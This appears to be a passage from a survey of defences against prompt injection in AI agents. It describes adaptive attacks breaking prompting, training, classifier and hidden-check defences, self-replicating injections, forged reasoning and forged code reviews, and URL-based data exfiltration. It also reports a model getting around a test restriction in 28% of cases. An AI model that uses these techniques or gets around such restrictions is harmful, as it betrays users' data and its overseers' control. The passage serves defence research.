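- Encoding converts the document into a format such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

In each version, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the document.

Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on an attack that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack worked between 50% and 60% of the time. A written warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the attack worked 8% of the time with datamarking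 and 1.8% with encoding.

Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them sharply because the model made mistakes decoding the text. GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns them can imitate them.

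A keyword attack is easy to score but also easy to recognise, because real documents don't contain instructions to reply with one word. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later examined why Spotlighting works. Google's researchers inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. They found that the markers helped mainly by breaking the attack's trigger phrases into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. They expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

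If that is right, Spotlighting doesn't work quite as its designers intended. They wanted to give the model a constant signal of where the text came from, but Google's finding suggests that the model often just fails to recognise the command. That would be little help against an attack with no recognisable trigger phrase. Google's finding also fits Ye and colleagues' result that a text's style can outweigh its role tag.

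In prompt sandwiching, an even simpler defence, the application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. This should help if injections work by distracting the model from its task. It helps much less against an injection that presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task, because repeating the request then gives the model another reason to take the step.

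### Training a model to ignore the wrong source

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy. The training examples contain conflicts between the system prompt, the user and tool output, and the model learns to follow whichever ranks higher. Instructions in a stranger's email should then have no authority, because the email reaches the mailbox assistant as tool output.

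StruQ, short for "structured queries", splits the input into an instruction part and a data part. Its designers fine-tuned models on examples with commands planted in the data, so that the models learned to answer only the instruction. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained with a similar aim. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% on a smaller selection of AgentDojo cases, compared with 35% for the ordinary Llama model. Meta SecAlign's training examples involved no tools, so the resistance it learned carried over to a new kind of task.

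Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks that acts on a model's internal representations. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for writing a refusal. Circuit Breakers instead trains the model to divert its internal state when it starts to resemble the state that produces harmful text, so that the harmful answer breaks down. In principle this should work however the user phrases the request, since it targets what the model is about to write.

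All three projects trained on attacks that their designers had generated in advance with a mix of fixed rules and automated search. Such training can fail against an attack that doesn't resemble the examples.

### Classifiers and hidden checks

A classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, that labels text as safe or unsafe. The application can run it on the input, the output or both, and replaces anything flagged with a standard refusal. Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are versions of BERT, an older kind of language model better suited to classifying text than writing it. Google doesn't publish Model Armor's design.

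In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) show how to build a simple detector. For malicious examples, they used text people had typed while practising for HackAPrompt, a prompt injection contest. For harmless examples, they used single sentences from passages in SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. They removed duplicates, very short entries and non-English characters, made the two groups equal in size, and trained four kinds of classifier on 80% of the resulting data. The most common words in the malicious group included "please", "ignore" and "instructions".

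This choice of examples could lead to errors in an office. Encyclopedia sentences state facts and rarely make requests, so a detector could score well on this data by treating every request as an attack. It might then flag a manager's email asking for the quarterly accounts and miss an injection written as a statement of company policy, because the statement is more like an encyclopedia sentence.

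Classifiers for harmful content check whether text contains, for instance, instructions for making a weapon, regardless of who wrote it. They help against jailbreaks because a classifier that screens the output can catch a dangerous answer whatever prompt produced it. They offer little protection to the mailbox assistant, since sales figures aren't harmful content. Attackers can also evade these classifiers, because they are models too. Within hours, UK AISI's experts got past OpenAI's combined safeguards, which included systems that monitor conversations.

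Two further defences rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and some suspicious text, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some tailored to it. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool outputs, not the user.

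### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and Carlini, who had also led the 2023 work on extracting ChatGPT's training data, joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations for this study. They argued that defence designers were repeating a mistake from the 2010s, when researchers published many defences against altered images that fool image classifiers but tested them only against attacks that took no account of the defence. As a result, others soon broke most of those defences with known attacks.

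The study used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use a model's internals to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In search attacks, a language model rewrites earlier attempts. In the fourth kind, people write the prompts. All four follow the same loop: propose some text, score the result, keep the most promising attempts, and use them to write the next ones. The search attack could make up to 800 attempts per test case, with a second model commenting on how close each came to succeeding.

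The researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. The results were as follows:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks to succeed. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defence, RPO, adds automatically optimised text to the prompt to block jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.
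- **Training.** The search attack raised Meta SecAlign's rate from the reported 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers on every jailbreak request and StruQ in every case tested. Against StruQ, the attacker usually imitated a system prompt.
- **Classifiers.** With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor. PIGuard did better, at 71%.
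- **Hidden checks.** The attacker got past Data Sentinel in every case, and could make the model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time once it did.

The classifiers failed partly because many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes. When a detector checks such a note in isolation, little in the text marks it as an attack. Flagging every similar note would block a lot of legitimate mail.

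More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, but they didn't know which defence, if any, was in use. Together they beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

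In some of the contest's challenges, attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. This probably reflects the contest's design more than the defence's effect, because each comparison used only one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, and contestants with a working attack kept resubmitting shorter versions of it for extra points.

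### Results for individual models

The study's 1% rate for Spotlighting came from combining it with Meta SecAlign, which already resisted static attacks, so it doesn't show how well Spotlighting works alone. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence did very little even before the attacker adapted. Nasr and colleagues say the version they tested uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so their result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

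The table shows the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo cases. The last column is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, and the rest are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median includes only cases where the attack eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts to succeed | Adaptive success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
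| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly how static tests can mislead. It resisted every static attack without any added defence, but the search attack succeeded against it in three quarters of cases. It still held up better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues believe an attacker with a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini nearly every time too, but they didn't test this. The 81% for Protect AI isn't comparable with the other figures because the researchers left out cases in which the detector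 mistook the secret itself for an attack and removed it.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted content, because their attack would certainly have failed against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Attempts, cost and layers

Defenders can argue that real attackers get less feedback and fewer attempts than these did, and the argument has some merit. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven of the same 12 defences with attackers who could see only whether an attempt had worked. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence still roughly doubled, from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These rises are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues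 found, although the models were different too.

Attackers also seem to need less knowledge of a defence than one might expect. The search attack beat MELON in about three quarters of cases before it was given a description of how MELON worked. Attackers can sometimes also practise on a copy of the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack on a real vending machine run by an AI agent in the company's office. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, had a description of the machine and a simulated copy to practise on. It then used its best attack on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

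Another reply is that a defence can help by making attacks harder, even if it can't stop them. The results in the table partly support this. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching raised the median number of attempts only from 13 to 14, but PIGuard raised it to 46 and stopped the attack altogether in 29% of cases. The difference between 13 and 46 matters little when a program can make 800 attempts, but it might matter to a criminal whose failed attempts all land in a company's mailbox. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers as a limited part of a wider defence, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were unsophisticated.

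Defenders also argue that several weak defences add up to a strong one. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they were trained on the same examples, they may miss the same attacks, and the second filter would then add almost no protection.

Nasr and colleagues' results allow a rough test of combining defences, because they tried the same ones on both the ordinary Llama model and Meta SecAlign, which is the same model with extra training. Adding that training slowed the search attack much more than it prevented it. With PIGuard, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Llama and 64% on Meta SecAlign, but the median number of attempts rose from 45 to 93. With MELON, the extra training cut the success rate from 95% to 84% and raised the median from 13 attempts to 77.

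*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that layers help if each one depends on something different, because the attacker then has to get past all of them at once. It cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time, and concludes that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns. Adding an unrelated check can't make an attack easier, but a trial is needed to show whether it makes the attack much harder.

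In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six cooperating agents by 14 routes. Despite rules in their system prompts, four of the six agents were open to at least one kind of overreach. Four added defences cut the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Cleaning the text that passed between agents cut indirect injection by 78%, signed messages cut injections from one agent to another by 91%, and giving each agent only the tools its job required eliminated attempts to gain extra privileges. The last two defences rely on ordinary code rather than text screening and would work even if injected text had misled an agent.

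Deep and colleagues also got their best results from ordinary code, their output filter. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 with only the default safety settings revealed all three secrets in the system prompt within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed them but took longer.

### Defences published since

Some researchers now test their new defences against an attacker who knows the design. *MINE* (2026) removes passages that seem irrelevant to the user's question before the model answers it. Its designers wrote an attack to get past this filter by planting two passages on the right topic at opposite ends of the document. With Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents, and the model still answered 85% of the questions correctly. On a second set, the attack succeeded 23.2% of the time and accuracy was 65%. No other defence in the comparison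 kept accuracy as high on either set.

These are good results for a defence that needs no training and takes less than a second per document. But they come from a single attack strategy that the defence's own designers chose, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a search to look for strategies they hadn't thought of. The test also involved only answering questions, with no tools for an attacker to misuse. The drop from one set of documents to the other suggests that the results depend a lot on the material.

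*PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, found that this is common. Defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others, and attacks that revised their approach did much better than fixed ones. It also describes a case that filters like *MINE*'s may never handle well, in which the attacker plants a false answer to the user's question. The planted text is relevant and contains no command, so a defence would have to check the facts to catch it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reached much the same conclusion from their example of the forged refund approval.

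Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection can contain the same attack thousands of times in slightly different words, so a developer who counts attacks without checking how varied they are could greatly overestimate how broad a model's training was.

### How developers train against injection now

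Nasr and colleagues drew one hopeful lesson from the earlier work on images, where training on a fixed list of attacks had failed but training on new attacks, generated against the model as it learned, had produced real resistance. OpenAI now does something similar, training an attacking model called GPT-Red at the same time as a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack, such as a successful injection. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and also finishing the original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing every task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

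OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it.

GPT-Red is also a better attacker than the automated methods of 2025. In a copy of an earlier public contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In Nasr and colleagues' study, people still did better than the automated attacks. The two results come from different tasks and count people's efforts differently, but they suggest that developers no longer have to depend on human testers for strong attacks.

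Ye and colleagues found that models trust text written in the style of their own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the same type of attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can evidently remove most of a known vulnerability. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol learned to recognise its own reasoning or only what forged reasoning tends to look like.

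The same uncertainty affects GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections, because GPT-Red had helped to train the model. OpenAI ran the test in settings it had held back from training, which rules out simple memorising of scenarios but not familiarity with the attacker. Anthropic's results show how much the attacker can matter, since Claude Sonnet 5 did far worse against a stronger version of Shade.

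New models don't always do better than older ones. In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two cheaper relatives of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Astra had resisted 99.79%, so Sol failed nearly 14 times as often. Luna, which OpenAI gave to free users, failed 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, if the two tests were the same. Both new models scored above 99.7% on tests of the instruction hierarchy, so a model can apparently learn almost perfectly which source outranks which and still follow some injections in tool outputs.

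OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes automated monitors that the company uses, in addition to training, to find and block injections. OpenAI can update the monitors much faster than it can retrain a model, and they sometimes catch people testing new attacks on its platform before those attacks are used elsewhere. The company also pays outside researchers for realistic attacks that could expose users' data. It advises users to give an agent specific tasks, because a broad request, such as dealing with all their email, makes it easier for a planted instruction to pass as part of the task.

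OpenAI concedes that prompt injection remains a "hard, open problem" and expects the work to continue, as it has with ordinary online scams. It also reports finding new threats as it gave GPT-Red more computing power. One appeared in September 2026, when GPT-Red found injections that made agents copy them into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and plans to train future models against it. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that an injected email could spread this way, but an automated attacker has now found the same danger in much more recent models.

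### False alarms and lost work

A defence can also fail by interfering with legitimate work. With either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. PIGuard's designers had set out to reduce this problem, which they called "overdefense". PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it also stopped very few attacks. PIGuard's better resistance to attacks may partly reflect how much it blocked.

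How much a defence harms a model's work also depends on the model. Spotlighting did not harm Gemini 2.5 Pro's work, but it cut the share of tasks Llama 3.3 70B completed from 57% to 39%. A company should therefore measure a defence's effect on its own model before using it.

False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless mail. In 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the one real attack. About 99% of its warnings will be false, and an employee who checks them may well stop doing so. Shaheer and colleagues trained their detector on data in which half the examples were attacks, and accuracy on such data is a poor guide to how many of a detector's alarms would be right in a real mailbox.

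OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 against injection didn't reduce its general abilities or, in tests designed to check for this, make it refuse more legitimate requests. But a trained model can still mistake legitimate text for an injection. In one of OpenAI's October tests, which warned models not to go past a restriction, GPT-6 Sol got around the restriction in 28% of cases at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI noted that models sometimes mistook the obstacles in its tests for prompt injections. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that ignores a warning it believes was planted is doing what its training against injection taught it to do.

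## Defences that limit what a deceived model can do

In Deep and colleagues' trials, the most durable defence was an output filter written in ordinary code, which works the same way whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do. Several designs apply this idea to a whole agent. Their designers assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, so they use conventional software to control what can happen next. David C advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after limiting those tools, a language model may not suit the task.

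The simplest defence is to limit a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Applied literally, this rule would stop the mailbox assistant from searching the company's files to answer a customer's question, which is one of the main reasons to have the assistant. More elaborate designs try to restore some of this ability while keeping the protection.

### CaMeL on the mailbox example

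In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. The first plans the work and calls the tools. Untrusted text goes only to the second, which has no tools. The application stores the second model's answers in named variables. The first model can tell the application to display these variables or pass them on, but never sees their contents.

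CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on this arrangement. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the first model, the planner, writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program step by step.

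Suppose the employee asks for a summary of new mail, and one of the new messages is the attacker's request for the sales figures.

1. The planner sees the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a program that fetches the new messages, has the second model summarise them and displays the summary.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and stores them in a variable.
3. The second model reads them, including the attacker's, and may well obey the planted passage. But it can only write text, so the most it can do is produce a bad summary.
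4. The interpreter displays the summary. The program has no step that searches the files or sends a message, so neither happens.

Other requests are harder to protect. If the employee asks the assistant to send the sales figures to the auditor who wrote that morning, the program has to get the auditor's address from the mail. An attacker who poses as the auditor could get the second model to return the wrong address, and the program would then send the figures to the attacker without any change to its steps. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in Willison's original design.

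CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system. A value derived from other values inherits their tags, so the interpreter can trace the supposed auditor's address to an outside email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. A policy might allow the assistant to send files only to addresses the company already trusts. The interpreter would then block the message or ask the employee to approve it.

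### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions, can determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted text can still influence which of those sequences occurs. If the employee asks for a text message whenever an urgent email arrives, a stranger can trigger one by sending an urgent email, but can't add a step that searches the files. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email, so trying 800 versions wouldn't help. The policies add a second guarantee about where data can go, which is only as good as the policies.

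CaMeL's designers didn't prove these guarantees, and *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two leaks in the tracking. In a simplified version of the first, a program records that a customer is rich and corrects the record if the balance turns out to be low. CaMeL marks the record as secret only if the correction runs, so when the balance is high, the record stays public and a later step can email it to anyone. The second leak involves a loop that reruns blocked programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts reveal all of it. The leaks matter mostly as evidence that such tracking is easy to get wrong, because an outsider can't write the program and an attack would need a planner that happened to write a suitable one.

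With this protection, models also complete far fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policy checks off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of them using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% using either model. These figures are imprecise because they come from 16 tasks, each run three times. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.2 on 96 tasks from all four AgentDojo environments. It completed 86.5% with no added defence and 36.5% under CaMeL's strictest setting, which also tracks information that leaks through a program's choice of steps.

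Separating the two models reduces the number of tasks agents complete, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to make the system work reasonably well.

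The banking tests also show that much of the protection comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the attack needed a step that a program written for the user's task would never include. A system can therefore score well on AgentDojo even if its data policies do little. With the policies off, attacks still succeeded in two of these 97 pairings, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that could call any tool the file named.

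### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it limits an injection | What it gives up |
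|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer didn't foresee, and any reasoning about results |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Changing the plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be divided up by document |
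| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only as variables it can't open | Tasks where the text itself sets out the steps |
| Code then execute | The planner writes the whole task as a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks that are too unpredictable to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Details of the message that the query leaves out |

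An attacker may gain little under the stricter patterns, such as map-reduce. For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself wrongly counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have done that by sending a fake invoice. The file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

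The looser patterns leave more room for attack. A plan that only lists which tools the agent may use can be too vague to protect anything. For example, an agent tidying a user's downloads might commit to two harmless commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, but an injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a shared drive. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that fixing the plan in advance would sacrifice little usefulness, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a message says. But an attacker could still influence a reply's contents, for example by making the assistant hide private data in invisible characters.

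Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They therefore recommend building agents for particular jobs and combining several design patterns, since one alone is unlikely to be enough.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and limits where labelled data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used it in FIDES, a planner built at Microsoft. Each piece of data has one label for whether to trust it and another for who may see it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, a summary of documents a and b has

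R(summary) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

where ∩ means the people who are in both sets. If Ana and Ben may read the sales figures, and Ben and Carla may read a contract, the assistant may send a summary of both only to Ben.

Trust labels combine in the same way. Once a stranger's email enters the context window, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and a policy can stop the model from sending messages outside the company. This lets software enforce the rule about dropping privileges, but it also means a single email could disable much of the assistant for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable. If the planner needs to know something about the email, a second model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no, because an attacker can do much less with that than with a paragraph.

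With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Under policy checks, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the checks, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables alone wasn't enough to stop them.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same tool calls and final response would solve it whatever the data contain, such as forwarding the newest email to a colleague. Doing everything on today's to-do list is data dependent because the agent has to read the list to know which tools to use. FIDES can handle some data-dependent tasks through its restricted answers, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that two-model designs have no solution when untrusted text sets out the required steps. That paper adapts the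 two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, but leaves out policies on data. It relies on restricting how the agent uses the second model and on redundancy within that model.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes other systems of this kind that track influence more finely than FIDES and CaMeL, including one that checks whether untrusted sources affected the sensitive details of a tool call.

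### Meta's Rule of Two

Labelling every value takes a lot of engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a checklist that a developer can apply to an existing agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

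An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C covers actions such as deleting files or making payments, as well as sending data out.

The mailbox assistant has all three properties, so the company has to remove or restrict one of them. It could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but then the assistant couldn't deal with new customers. It could remove B by denying access to the mailbox and files, but then the assistant couldn't do most of its job. Or it could restrict C by letting the assistant send messages only to trusted recipients or after the employee has checked the draft. The third option probably suits most offices best, because the assistant can still read and search everything.

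The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on how the developer classifies things, such as whether a colleague's email counts as trusted. That email can be malicious if an attacker controls the colleague's account, or if the colleague's own assistant has passed on one of the self-copying injections that OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered. Meta says that following the rule doesn't make an agent secure, and that developers should still give the agent as few permissions as possible. It also expects some useful agents, such as those that work unsupervised in the background, to be difficult to fit within the rule.

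### Credentials, sandboxes and outbound links

Keeping passwords and access tokens out of the prompt stops the model from repeating them. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault that does this. The agent names a service, and software outside the agent's reach adds the credential to the request, but only if the request goes to the right address. In one test, the agent's code made an authenticated call to GitHub although it held no credential. The credential also did not appear in the responses from three outside services that send back whatever they receive.

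All 16 checks gave the expected result, but this was a small test by the company that makes the vault, and it didn't include an attempt to hijack the agent with an injection. Kenney and colleagues say that a vault barely reduces the danger of a credential with too many permissions. A hijacked agent can delete a code repository without seeing the token if the vault attaches it to the request. The company running the agent should therefore use separate credentials for reading and writing, and give the agent only the one it needs.

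A sandbox limits what an agent can reach. It can block access to the user's other files and allow connections only to approved addresses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, also describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. An injection on a web page then can't make the agent access the user's bank account, but the agent also can't pay the user's bills.

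Attackers often send data out by adding it to a web address. Some developers stop agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already in a public index, which is unlikely to include one just made up to carry stolen data. This closes a large channel, but the choice of which public page to open can still carry information. Choosing one of 1,024 pages conveys ten bits, so two such choices could in principle convey a six-digit code.

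OpenAI uses a related control called Safe Url in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Deep Research. It is meant to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains this by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends putting an agent under the same controls as a human in its position.

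These published controls are much narrower than CaMeL. Safe Url checks what leaves the system but doesn't stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. But it is easier than CaMeL to add to a product that people use for unpredictable tasks. The Frontier Model Forum mentions CaMeL as one design that developers have produced, and suggests combining fixed controls with classifiers because fixed controls alone may reduce usefulness too much.

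### Asking the user and keeping records

Many of these designs ask the user when the software can't decide. This works best for rare actions that are easy to understand, such as sending a file to a new address. If the assistant asks about every step, people start approving requests without reading them. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. The Frontier Model Forum says it is an open question whether some confirmation screens create only an illusion of oversight. Neither the Forum nor Meta reports how often users approve something harmful.

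Attackers can also mislead a user who is paying attention. Choi and colleagues planted a forged code review record in the description of a proposed code change. Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, then treated the change as already checked. They asked the user before merging it, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged review and made the merge look safe. A developer who inspected the real code might have noticed the problem, but would have had to repeat the work the agent was supposed to do.

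A second model that screens actions for the user can make this worse. In another test, Meta's AlignmentCheck sent 14 of 108 attacks to a human reviewer. Only one of the 14 warnings gave the right reason, so the other 13 would have directed the reviewer to the wrong problem.

Logs are useful after an attack, and sometimes during one. David C recommends logging tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. But a full log of the mailbox assistant would contain copies of the company's private mail, and perhaps access tokens. Kenney and colleagues advise removing credentials from logs while still recording which service the agent used and whether a policy allowed the call.

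### Attacks on these designs

Choi and colleagues' forged code review is an example of what they call agent data injection. The planted text imitates the format of data that the agent trusts, such as the sender's name on an email or the record of an earlier tool call, but contains no command. In the mailbox example, the body of a stranger's email might contain what looks like a second email from the finance director. The agent continues with the employee's task but uses false information.

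AgentDojo's ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 49.1% for 108 data injections written for the study. Fixing the plan in advance reduced the data injections' success rate only to 40.7%, because the agent could follow the plan and still use the wrong data. The table compares three other defences with the undefended agent.

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
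|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 0% | 36.5% |

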